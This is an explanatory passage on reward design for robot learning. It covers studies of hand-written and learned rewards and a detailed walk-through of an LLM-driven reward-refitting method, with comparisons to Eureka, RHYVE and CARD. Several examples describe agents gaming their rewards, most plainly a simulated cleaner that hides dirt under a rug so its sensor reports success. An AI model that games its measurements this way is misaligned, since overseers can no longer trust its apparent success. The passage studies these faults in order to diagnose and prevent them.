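In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task used a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps and was supposed to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty.

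The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise the reward until time ran out.

Even so, 53 percent of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when the two were as far apart as possible. A designer who trained an agent only on an easy layout could have missed the fault.

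The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the numbers are used. Most (83 percent) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is reasonable as a list of preferences, but a learning algorithm adds up the reward over time.

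When the food is nine steps from the water, the longest walk on the smaller grid, a lucky trip earns 2.7 points on the way to the food and 10 points for ten steps of eating before thirst returns. It then loses 9 points on the walk back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns up to 8.4 points. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

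People who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with different discount factors. The ranking of the rewards under one discount factor was almost no help in predicting their ranking under another.

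A problem with testing a reward by training a policy and measuring its success, as Eureka does, is that the score depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward.

The study covers one small artificial task and gave participants only an hour, but the task was unusually forgiving. Participants could have succeeded by giving 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, since all the available algorithms could learn from that, yet 97 percent added other rewards. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 experts, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

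### Rewards that pick up incidental features

Learning a reward from comparisons avoids having to choose numbers, but the learned reward can be wrong even if every comparison is right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In three simulated robot tasks, they used each benchmark's own reward to decide which of two attempts was better, so every comparison was correct. For each task, they trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

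| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the poor policy than for the good one. The training algorithm had therefore worked correctly, and the problem was the reward.

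In the feeding task, the network should have learned to reward a short distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the attempts in its data approached the mouth from the front, where a simpler rule that gives a higher score the further back the spoon is works equally well. Both rules give a score of −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth. When it is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct rule still gives −10, but the simpler one gives +10. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

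The robot in the reaching task learned to fold its arm and spin. Faster joint movement went along with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the reward network learned this weak correlation. Spinning moved the joints much faster than anything in the data, and at those speeds the small bonus for speed outweighed everything else. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the network's inputs. The same step did not help in the feeding task, because the feature the network had misused there, the distance to the mouth, is relevant to the task.

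Scratching an itch requires touching the right spot, moving far enough along the skin and not pressing too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it did not learn to combine them, even when it was made larger or given more data. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

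Some rewards that predicted 99.5 percent of comparisons correctly trained worse policies than others that predicted 98.5 percent. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data, a possible remedy, made performance worse.

Collecting new comparisons during training is a more promising remedy, because the judge then sees the new behaviour that the reward has encouraged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

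Recent work uses language models to keep learned rewards from depending on incidental features. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person means that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage, but the robot may learn to avoid laptops. Amin and colleagues give GPT-4o descriptions of the person's demonstrations and of other attempts at the same task, and ask what intention explains the difference. When the robot later meets an unfamiliar object, the model picks the familiar object that plays the same part in that intention, and the robot applies its old reward as if the new object were the familiar one. If the intention is to pack art supplies, the robot treats modelling clay, but not a toothbrush, as a paintbrush.

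Amin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. It more accurately predicted which of two attempts a person would prefer than the next best method did, by 7 percent on the two simpler tasks and 20 percent on the two harder ones. In trials with a physical arm, it also favoured the intended objects. But these tests measure how well the reward ranks a given set of attempts. The rewards in Tien and colleagues' experiments also looked good on that measure before training began. The method also depends on the language model's guess about the intention, and it can't abstain when that guess is uncertain.

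### Missing information

Some faults remain however well the reward fits the data, because neither the reward nor the judge receives the relevant information. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues learned a reward that gave a success rate of 97.3 percent. When they withheld the position of the food from the reward network, although the comparisons still depended on it, the success rate fell to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the task was still learnable without this information.

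In 2026, Osei trained a simulated cleaner that hid dirt under a rug, where its sensor could not detect it. Osei also wrote two simple policies by hand, one that covered dirt and one that carried it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were almost identical, at 24.0 and 23.9 out of 24, but the first policy disposed of no dirt and the second disposed of an average of 3.6 loads out of 4. Changing the weight on the sensor's score could not separate the two policies.

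Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or ending an attempt while still carrying some, and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning. The retrained agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the paper's own accounts show one load still undelivered at the end. Osei also had to know both tricks in advance to write the penalty, so it does not protect against tricks that nobody has noticed.

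Human judges have the same limitation. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, from the benchmark rewards they used for comparison because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". That made the comparison fair, but a robot that learns only from such judgments gets little feedback that would teach it to avoid straining its motors. The flipped brick and the false grasp, which human judges missed, both date from 2017, six years before researchers began using GPT-4 to write rewards for robots.

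## The self-alignment algorithm step by step

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a person taught a robot one task by comparing hundreds of pairs of clips. Zeng and colleagues use GPT-4 both to write the reward function and to make the comparisons. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers in the reward function until the function ranks the robot's attempts as GPT-4 does. Zeng and Xu (2023) describe an earlier version, with its prompts and data handling, in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*. They chose the name "self-alignment" because every signal that corrects the reward comes from the model that proposed it.

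### The assumption and the two loops

The method assumes that the language model ranks attempts the same way a person pursuing the true reward would, and no step of the algorithm tests this assumption. Zeng and Xu justify it by supposing that the model has "an internal goal or intrinsic understanding of tasks".

The assumption covers only rankings. Zeng and Xu didn't trust language models to choose exact numbers or to predict the small movements that make up a demonstration of the skill. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, infers a reward from expert demonstrations by alternating between training a policy and correcting the reward. Self-alignment alternates in the same way but uses rankings instead of demonstrations.

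Let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the reward, and $D$ for a set of pairs of attempts that the judge has put in order. The algorithm looks for the numbers that are most probable given those judgments:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta P(\theta \mid D) = \arg\max_\theta P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The prior, $P(\theta)$, is how plausible the numbers were before the judge answered. The likelihood, $P(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the judge's answers if those numbers were right, and it comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

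1. Ask the language model for a reward function with adjustable numbers.
2. Train the policy on that reward for a while.
3. Take five attempts by the current policy and five from the record of earlier training.
4. Rank the ten attempts by their return under the current reward.
5. Describe the ten attempts in text and ask the language model to rank them.
6. Collect the pairs on which the two rankings disagree, and add as many pairs on which they agree.
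7. If any pairs are in dispute, refit the numbers to the collected pairs, and keep the new numbers only if they bring the rankings closer together.
8. If no pairs are in dispute but the robot rarely succeeds, ask the language model which numbers to raise or lower.
9. Go back to step 2.

Training the policy is the inner loop, and correcting the reward is the outer loop.

### From a description to a program

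The prompt leads the language model to the reward code in four steps. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate answers before giving the final one.

In Zeng and Xu's version, the model first reads the robot's programming interface and a list of the available sensor readings, then describes the skill in ordinary language. They start with ordinary language because the model's extensive training on it helps the model describe the skill more fully and coherently. The model then selects the readings that the skill needs and explains its choice. For touching an object, it kept the positions of the joints and the object and discarded the joints' velocities.

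In the third step, the model lists "dos and don'ts", meaning observations to encourage and outcomes to avoid. With the don'ts, the reward can penalize some mistakes more than others, whereas learning from demonstrations tends to treat everything the expert didn't do as equally bad. The three penalties in GPT-4's drawer reward are all don'ts. In the last step, the model turns its answers into a Python function.

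Zeng and Xu add several rules about the code. The model must use continuous formulas where it can, so that small improvements earn small rewards. It must always penalise collisions, so this requirement comes from the people who wrote the prompt. Every weight, bonus and threshold must be a named argument with a starting value, never a number written in the body of the function, so that the outer loop can change the values without editing the program.

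The model also gives the widest sensible range for each number. In one example, the weight on reaching an object must be at least 0.1, with no upper limit, and the collision penalty must be −0.1 or lower. Later updates can therefore change the size of a penalty but can't turn it into a bonus.

The program's structure stays fixed from here on, including any awkward choices. In a reward for touching an object, the model used one number, initially 5, as both the contact force above which a penalty applies and the size of that penalty. Raising the permitted force from 5 to 8 newtons would also raise the penalty from 5 points to 8, and refitting cannot separate the two. If the first program did not run, Zeng and Xu had a person correct it once before training began.

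### Training while the reward changes

Zeng and colleagues train the policy with a standard algorithm, either soft actor-critic (SAC) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Zeng and Xu used DrQ-v2 and updated the reward every 10,000 steps. After each reward update, the policy continues from what it has already learned, whereas Eureka trains a new policy for every candidate reward.

SAC and DrQ-v2 reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer. Each entry normally includes the reward the robot received at the time, which becomes outdated when the reward function changes. *PEBBLE* (2021), which learns a reward from a trainer's feedback, recalculates the reward for every stored step after each change. This made training more stable and greatly improved performance.

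Zeng and Xu do the same thing more flexibly. They store the quantities the program uses to compute the reward, rather than the reward itself. These include the distance to the object and whether the gripper touched it. When the training algorithm draws an old step from the buffer, it recalculates the reward with the latest numbers. The stored quantities also supply the text the judge reads.

### Ten attempts, described by how they ended

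At each update, the algorithm needs attempts that differ enough to compare. The five new attempts show what the current policy does, but they may be nearly identical if the policy has settled on one behavior. The five from the replay buffer add variety.

Zeng and Xu sort the data in the buffer by reward into ten bins and draw one sample from each bin that isn't empty. Drawing at random from the whole buffer would mostly return whatever the robot has done most often, so if the buffer held thousands of attempts that hovered near a drawer and three that moved it, random draws would almost always miss those three. With the bins, an attempt that moved the drawer has a good chance of appearing if its reward sets it apart.

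The language model judges each attempt from only one line of text, which gives the values of the reward's features at the last step. In a task where a robot pushes a pair of scissors to a target, the line gives the distance from gripper to scissors, the distance from scissors to target and whether the robot has collided with anything. The model's information is therefore limited to the final values of quantities that the designer chose to measure.

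The return uses more information than the judge does, because it adds up the reward from every step. Two attempts that finish in the same position look identical to the judge but can have very different returns if one got there sooner.

### Ranking by stage

Zeng and colleagues have the model rank attempts by the stage of the task they reached. If the task is to open a drawer, attempts in which the robot started to pull rank highest, followed by those in which it only touched the handle, then those in which it was still approaching the handle.

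The ranking is deliberately coarse because the model can misrank attempts whose numbers differ by only about 0.001. Under Zeng and Xu's prompt, the model first picks out the successful attempts, then groups the unsuccessful ones so that similar attempts aren't ranked against each other. It chooses one attempt to represent each group and ranks two groups only when one is significantly better. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs remain unranked.

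They print an example with five attempts at pushing the scissors. None had succeeded, since success meant coming within 5 centimetres of the target.

| Attempt | Gripper to scissors | Scissors to target | Model's group | Reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 cm | 12.6 cm | First | −0.62 |
| 1 | 2.6 cm | 14.0 cm | Second | −0.68 |
| 2 | 2.3 cm | 15.4 cm | Second | −0.70 |
| 3 | 2.7 cm | 15.3 cm | Second | −0.73 |
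| 0 | 2.4 cm | 18.3 cm | Third | −0.80 |

The model ranked attempt 4 above attempt 1 and attempt 1 above attempt 0. This ranking is sensible, but the grouping is somewhat arbitrary because the 1.4-centimetre gap between the first and second groups is about as large as the differences within the second group.

The last column uses the weights in force at the time, 9.32 for reaching the scissors and 3.16 for pushing them. The resulting ranking matches the model's, even though reaching had almost three times the weight of pushing, because the distances from gripper to scissors are so similar that they have little effect. For these five attempts, the rankings could therefore differ only because of earlier steps, which count towards the return but don't appear in the text.

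Zeng and Xu also include the full reward code in the prompt and tell the model that it provided that function. The judge can therefore see the designer's reasoning when it ranks the attempts. In R*, a related method from 2025 described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model instead writes critic programs that make the comparisons.

### Disputed and agreed pairs

Ten attempts form 45 pairs, or fewer once the model has grouped similar attempts. For each pair the model has ordered, the algorithm compares that order with the order of the returns. If the two orders disagree, the pair is a ranking discrepancy and goes into the data set $D$. The algorithm then adds an equal number of randomly chosen pairs on which the two orders agree.

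The agreed pairs preserve comparisons the reward already gets right, which could be reversed if the reward were fitted to the disputed pairs alone.

The algorithm then looks for numbers that make the judge's answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,D} \log \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

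where $\tau_i$ is the attempt that the judge prefers in each pair and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the return under the numbers $\theta$. If every permitted value of $\theta$ was equally plausible beforehand, the numbers that minimise this sum are also the most probable ones. Zeng and Xu's printed formula omits the logarithm from its final expression, a slip that anyone rebuilding the method needs to correct.

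Both versions of the method set $\beta$, the assumed reliability of the judge, to 0.9.

### A worked example

Zeng and colleagues' drawer policy learned to keep hold of the handle instead of pulling it, which is the kind of error the fit has to correct. Suppose the reward has two features, contact with the handle and distance pulled, each with a weight of 1. In one attempt, the robot holds the handle throughout and never pulls, so its average contact is 1 and its average pull is 0. In a second attempt, it pulls but loses its grip half the time, so its average contact is 0.5 and its average pull is 0.1.

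The average reward per step is 1 for holding and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for pulling. The reward favours holding, but the judge prefers pulling because the drawer has moved. The Bradley-Terry model gives the judge's answer a probability of

$$P(\text{pull} \succ \text{hold}) = \frac{e^{0.9 \times 0.6}}{e^{0.9 \times 0.6} + e^{0.9 \times 1}} \approx 0.41$$

If the pull weight rises to 10, pulling earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per step and holding still earns 1. The probability of the judge's answer is then

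$$P(\text{pull} \succ \text{hold}) = \frac{e^{0.9 \times 1.5}}{e^{0.9 \times 1.5} + e^{0.9 \times 1}} \approx 0.61$$

The two attempts tie at a pull weight of 5, and any higher weight puts them in the judge's order.

Lowering the contact weight would also resolve this disagreement, but it could change a ranking on which the judge and the original reward agree. If a third attempt never touches the handle or moves the drawer, both rank holding the handle above it.

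| Contact weight | Pull weight | Probability of "pulling beats holding" | Probability of "holding beats doing nothing" | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

If only the disputed pair counted, the last of these three settings, which gives no reward for contact, would be best. A robot trained on it would have no incentive to touch the handle until it happened to move the drawer. When the agreed pair also counts, the middle setting is best.

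The example uses the average reward per step, while Zeng and Xu's formula adds up the reward over the whole attempt. Their attempts last 25 steps, so the gap of 0.4 per step becomes a gap of 10, and the original weights would give the judge's answer a probability of about 1 in 8,100 instead of 0.41. The formula would then treat the judge as almost infallible, and a single mistaken answer could outweigh many correct ones. Anyone rebuilding the method has to choose $\beta$ together with the length of the attempts and the size of the rewards.

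### Searching for better numbers

We can compare three settings by hand, but a real reward has perhaps four to seven numbers, each of which can take any value in a range. Computing the exact probability of one setting requires dividing by a total over all possible settings, and for continuous numbers that total is an integral that usually has no formula. Metropolis-Hastings sampling avoids computing this total, as Hoegerman and Losey (2023) explain in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*. It compares only two settings at a time, and the total cancels out of each comparison.

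The search starts from the current numbers $\theta$. At each step it proposes a nearby alternative $\theta'$ and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(\theta' \mid D)}{P(\theta \mid D)}\right\}$$

The search always accepts a proposed move to a more probable setting and sometimes accepts one to a less probable setting. With only the disputed pair from the worked example and all settings equally plausible beforehand, it would always accept a change in the pull weight from 1 to 10, and would accept the reverse 67 percent of the time, because 0.41 divided by 0.61 is 0.67. The occasional moves to less probable settings keep the search from getting stuck at a setting that is only better than its neighbours. Over many steps, the search visits settings in proportion to their probability.

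Hoegerman and Losey point out that robot learning from demonstrations involves a second intractable sum, over everything the person could have demonstrated instead. Comparing two attempts avoids this problem because the denominator has only two terms.

Zeng and Xu adapted their fitting code from *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library that learns a person's reward from comparisons or full rankings and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zeng and Xu had to loosen that assumption because their rewards also contain thresholds. In the touching task, the model first set the minimum contact force at 1 newton. It later classed gentler touches as successful, and the fit lowered the minimum to 0.127 newtons.

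Much of the library is for choosing which question to ask next, since a person can answer only a limited number. Self-alignment doesn't need this step because its judge can be queried often enough to rank whichever ten attempts are sampled.

### How far the numbers may move

A sudden large change in the reward could disrupt a policy halfway through training, so the algorithm limits each update. It runs four searches in parallel, which can move each current value by up to 1, 3, 5 and 10 respectively. It also keeps every value within the range that the language model set at the start.

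Suppose that in the worked example only the pull weight can change, and that each search ends at the top of its window.

| Largest change allowed | New pull weight | Probability of the judge's answer | Order now matches the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.43 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 10 | 11 | 0.63 | Yes |

Zeng and Xu select the result that removes the most discrepancies and break ties by choosing the values closest to the current ones. The algorithm would therefore choose a pull weight of 6, although 11 makes the judge's answer more probable.

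The chosen numbers still have to pass the acceptance rule, which is separate from the accept-or-reject step inside the search. The algorithm adopts them only if the inconsistency between the two rankings falls and then settles. Otherwise it keeps the old numbers and training continues.

Counting discrepancies also avoids a weakness of the likelihood, which the fit can always improve for an already correct ranking by making all the weights larger. If the weights in the worked example rise from 1 and 10 to 2 and 20, the probability of the judge's answer rises from 0.61 to 0.71, but the ranking of the attempts and the number of discrepancies stay the same.

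### When the rankings agree but the robot fails

Rankings can agree because every attempt fails in the same way. If no attempt has moved the drawer, the pull term is zero in every return whatever its weight, so comparing those attempts can't show whether the weight is too low.

Zeng and colleagues therefore use a second mechanism when no pairs are in dispute but the success rate is low. The threshold is 50 percent for policies trained with SAC and 10 percent for those trained with PPO. The language model reviews the attempts, identifies what is holding the robot back and suggests which numbers to raise or lower. The algorithm then chooses the size of the change from the same four distances, 1, 3, 5 and 10.

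Calculating a success rate requires a test of success, which the ranking step does not need. In Zeng and Xu's version, the trigger was the language model's own judgment that none of the attempts had succeeded. They told the model in the prompt that the rankings were consistent and had it go through the attempts one by one, naming the main obstacle in each and the reward terms related to it. The model then counted how often each term came up.

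That prompt also asked for recommended values, and a printed answer shows why a direction of change is safer to use than a specific value. The robot had to grasp and lift an object, but all ten attempts ended between 17 and 49 centimetres away without touching it. The model recommended a distance weight of 2, a contact bonus of 10 and a height weight of 4, each double its starting value. Doubling all three keeps the balance between them the same and only reduces the relative effect of the collision penalty, which stayed at 10. The model also wrongly counted ten mentions each of the contact bonus and the height weight, although its analyses of the first three attempts mention only the distance weight.

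The diagnosis was reasonable, since the robot wasn't getting close enough to touch the object. Little more could have been learned from the rankings, because at the last step the ten attempts differed only in their distance from the object, and any positive distance weight would have put them in the same order.

Zeng and Xu choose the size of a change by keeping the value that improves the robot's performance most. This is slower than refitting to a ranking, because it presumably means training the policy for some time with each candidate value.

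### How the weights moved in two tasks

Zeng and Xu print the weights from a run of the scissors task, in which both mechanisms played a part.

| Iteration | How the weights changed | Reaching | Pushing | Staying at the target | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting values | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | Raised in the direction the model suggested | 10.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 3 | Refitted to the rankings | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 | −10.7 |
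| 4 | Refitted | 2.1 | 12.7 | 8.0 | −14.1 |
| 5 | Refitted | 2.6 | 20.9 | 9.2 | −16.0 |
| 10 | Refitted | 2.5 | 21.1 | 9.3 | −16.0 |

At first the robot stayed away from the scissors, which Zeng and Xu attribute to the large area in which it risked a collision. The model suggested raising the weight on reaching, and the algorithm added 10, its largest step. By the third iteration the robot was touching the scissors, but it stayed there instead of pushing them, the same fault as in the drawer task.

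The ranking comparison can detect this kind of disagreement. The language model preferred attempts that left the scissors nearer the target, and two refits raised the weight on pushing from 3.2 to 20.9. Each refit raised the weight by more than 5, which only the widest window could have produced. The robot began to push in the right direction at the fourth iteration and pushed further at the fifth, after which the weights barely changed.

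The weight on reaching rose from 0.5 to 10.5 and then fell most of the way back. A high weight helped while the robot was learning to approach the scissors but did harm once it had learned to do so. Zeng and Xu compare this to a curriculum, in which a learner practises one part of a task before moving on to the next.

The pattern is less tidy in a task where a robot has to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal. According to Zeng, Mu and Shao's project page, the weight on approaching the cube started to level off at iteration 5, as the robot began to reach it. By iteration 12, the robot was grasping the cube and carrying it to random places, and the weights on reaching the goal and staying there were rising quickly. At iteration 23, it was hurrying towards the goal and dropping the cube on the way. The weights on approaching and grasping, which had slowed or stopped rising, went up again.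 By iteration 35, the robot was carrying the cube close to the goal but not exactly to it, and the two goal weights were still rising, though they levelled off a few iterations later.

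## Tests of self-alignment and of the methods that followed

In the cube task the weights eventually levelled off, but stable weights don't prove that a robot has learned the task. Zeng and colleagues measured how often the trained robots succeeded in nine simulated tasks. They used GPT-4 as both designer and judge and repeated each training run with five random seeds, which vary the starting conditions and the policy's random choices.

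### Nine simulated tasks

Six of the tasks come from ManiSkill2: picking up a cube, picking up a mug, inserting a peg, opening a cabinet drawer, opening a cabinet door and pushing a chair. The other three run in Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator and include the cabinet task on which Ma and colleagues had tested Eureka.

The main comparison was with a fixed reward, meaning the one GPT-4 first proposed, with its starting weights left alone. Zeng and colleagues also trained robots on the reference rewards and compared their method with Text2Reward and Eureka. Robots trained on the adjusted rewards generally learned faster than those trained on the fixed ones and succeeded more often by the end of training. Chair pushing is a good example:

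| Reward for pushing the chair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference reward, at its peak | 35.34% |
| GPT-4's reward, fixed | 60.59% |
| GPT-4's reward, adjusted by self-alignment | 83.65% |

The adjusted reward's success rate was 48 percentage points higher than the reference reward's. GPT-4's first proposal accounts for 25 of those points, and self-alignment added the other 23. The 23-point figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists the fixed chair reward's success rate as 0.69 instead of about 0.61. If 0.69 is right, adjusting the weights added closer to 15 points.

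The reference reward may have performed poorly because it is misspecified or merely because it is hard to learn from, and a success rate measured after limited training can't distinguish between the two.

### How the robot learned to pull

Zeng and colleagues describe in detail a correction to the reward for the robot that kept its hand on the drawer handle. GPT-4 ranked attempts in which the robot had begun to pull above those in which it only held on, but the reward was often higher for holding on. Refitting the reward raised the weight on pulling relative to reaching, and the robot learned to pull.

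This fault was well suited to the method. The reward already had a term for pulling, so changing that term's weight could fix the fault. The text given to GPT-4 included the drawer's position, and only some attempts moved the drawer, so the two rankings could differ.

One successful correction doesn't show how often the method catches a faulty reward. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known errors, for instance by cutting the pulling weight in a working reward to a tenth of its value, and count how many the ranking comparison flagged. They would also have to count how often it flagged a sound reward. Zeng and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiments don't give a detection rate. Final success rates are a poor substitute because they also depend on whether the refit fixed the fault and whether the policy then had time to learn.

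### What produced the improvement

Zeng and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. They used it to separate the effect of refitting to GPT-4's ranking from the effect of the directed changes, in which GPT-4 suggests which weights to raise or lower.

Outside the cube task, refitting the reward to the rankings alone raised success only slightly above that of the fixed reward, so most of the improvement appeared only when GPT-4 could also suggest directions of change. In the cube task, the robot trained with the fixed reward succeeded about 1 percent of the time, with a spread of 2 percentage points. A reward that so rarely leads to success leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it also produces few good attempts for a judge to rank highly.

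The ablation matters because the directed changes depend on information from outside the language model. The simulator's success check triggered the changes when the robot was failing and determined when to stop them. GPT-4 chose the direction of the changes but, unlike in Zeng and Xu's earlier version, did not have to detect failures on its own.

Training with the fixed reward did not use the success rate. Access to this information could therefore explain part of the difference between the two, regardless of how good GPT-4's rankings were. A useful control would have used the same success rate to trigger changes to randomly chosen weights.

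The success check also produced the final scores, so a robot that passed it in a way the designer would dislike counted as a success both while the weights were changing and at the end.

### When the judge misranks

GPT-4 often made mistakes when the numbers describing two attempts differed by only about 0.001. The fitting formula limits the damage from such mistakes. For a pair in which the judge prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$, the pull on a weight $w_k$ is

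$$\beta\,(1 - P)\,\big(f_k(\tau_i) - f_k(\tau_j)\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the current reward gives to the judge's answer and $f_k(\tau)$ is the total of feature $k$ over the attempt. If $P$ is about one half and $\beta$ is 0.9, a difference of 0.1 in the feature produces a pull of 0.045. A difference of 0.001 produces a pull of 0.00045, a hundred times smaller, so a wrong answer about a near-tie hardly moves the weights.

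This protection has two gaps. GPT-4 saw only the last step of each attempt, so two attempts that looked nearly tied in the text could have very different total rewards, and a careless answer about them would have as much influence as a considered one. The algorithm also chooses among its four searches by counting the discrepancies each one removes, and this count gives a mistake about a near-tie the same weight as a real disagreement about whether the robot should pull.

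A persistent mistake could also block the directed changes, which begin only when no pairs are in dispute. Ranking by stage and grouping similar attempts, as Zeng and colleagues did, makes all of these problems less likely.

Coarse ranking does not help with every mistake. When GPT-4 ranked the least open of three drawers first, the best and worst drawer positions differed by 0.056, more than 50 times the difference that caused mistakes elsewhere. Fixing that mistake needed a clearer task description.

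### The comparison with Eureka

Self-alignment used far fewer GPT-4 tokens than Eureka. A token is a word or part of a word, and language model providers usually charge by the token. Eureka has GPT-4 write 16 complete reward programs in every round, while self-alignment has it write one program at the start and afterwards mostly rank ten short lines of text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, later measured Eureka's use on 12 simulated robot tasks. Eureka made 96 queries per task and used an average of about 663,000 tokens.

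The comparison of success rates is harder to interpret, because Zeng and colleagues gave Eureka only 5 epochs of training per round, against 100 for self-alignment. An epoch is one cycle of collecting attempts and updating the policy. Short rounds reduce the computation needed to train a policy for every candidate reward, but after five epochs most policies can do very little. If all 16 score zero, the success check cannot rank them, and Eureka's advice to rewrite such rewards could lead GPT-4 to discard one that only needed more training time.

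In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem on the Isaac Gym cabinet task. They saved a policy at several points in its training, briefly trained copies of each saved version on different rewards, and compared the copies' success. Early in training, the winning reward either changed from one comparison to the next or was a simple one that encouraged general progress. A different reward won consistently only once the policy had become more capable. Training the copies for longer identified that reward earlier but took more computation. The researchers did not test Eureka's five-epoch schedule, but their results suggest that Eureka compared rewards too soon.

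Their study also offers another explanation for self-alignment's gains. Wu and colleagues trained a robot on the simple progress reward first and then switched it to one closer to the task's own definition of success:

| Training on the cabinet task | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Progress reward, then an early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
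| Progress reward, then a switch twice as late | 0.233 | 0.089 |

These are averages over eight seeds, and results varied a lot between seeds. No judge ranked any attempts in this experiment. The robot did better because the reward changed at a suitable time. In Zeng and Xu's scissors task, self-alignment likewise raised the weight for reaching early in training and lowered it later. Some of its benefit may therefore come from varying the reward during training, even when the starting weights had no error for a judge to find.

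No fixed schedule worked equally well for every reward. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sets of rewards written by language models, the early switch raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set and from 0.211 to 0.639 with the other. An algorithm that reacts to the robot's current behaviour, as self-alignment does, might do better here than a fixed schedule, but Zeng and colleagues did not compare the two.

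### CARD: comparing successes with failures

Sun and colleagues' own method, CARD, also compares the reward's ranking of attempts with a second ranking, but it gets the second ranking from the simulator rather than a language model. The simulator marks each attempt as a success or failure, and CARD checks that the reward scores the successes higher.

In CARD, a language model writes the first reward program, and the system trains a policy on it and stores the resulting attempts. The model then receives a report and revises the program. Before training a policy on a revised program, CARD uses that program to score the stored attempts. If the program ranks them badly, CARD skips training and sends the model the details of one successful and one failed attempt, along with the share of correct comparisons. If the ranking is good enough, CARD trains a new policy and sends the model the policy's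 success rate, the history of each reward term, and selected steps from the policy's best and worst attempts.

Sun and colleagues call a reward order-preserving if the lowest-scoring success still beats the highest-scoring failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the attempt, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In practice, CARD allows some exceptions and accepts a reward function once its accuracy at ordering successes and failures exceeds 0.8.

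CARD divides by $|\tau|$ because many simulators end an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so a failed attempt can collect more reward just by lasting longer. But the division can also hide a fault in the reward. Suppose a robot opens a drawer in 40 steps in one attempt, earning 0.9 points per step, and hovers by the handle for 200 steps in another, earning 0.4 per step. The successful attempt has the higher average, so CARD accepts the reward. But training maximises the total, and hovering earns 80 points against 36 for opening the drawer. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering still earns more, about 35 points against 30. The check works better in simulators that let every attempt run for the same number of steps.

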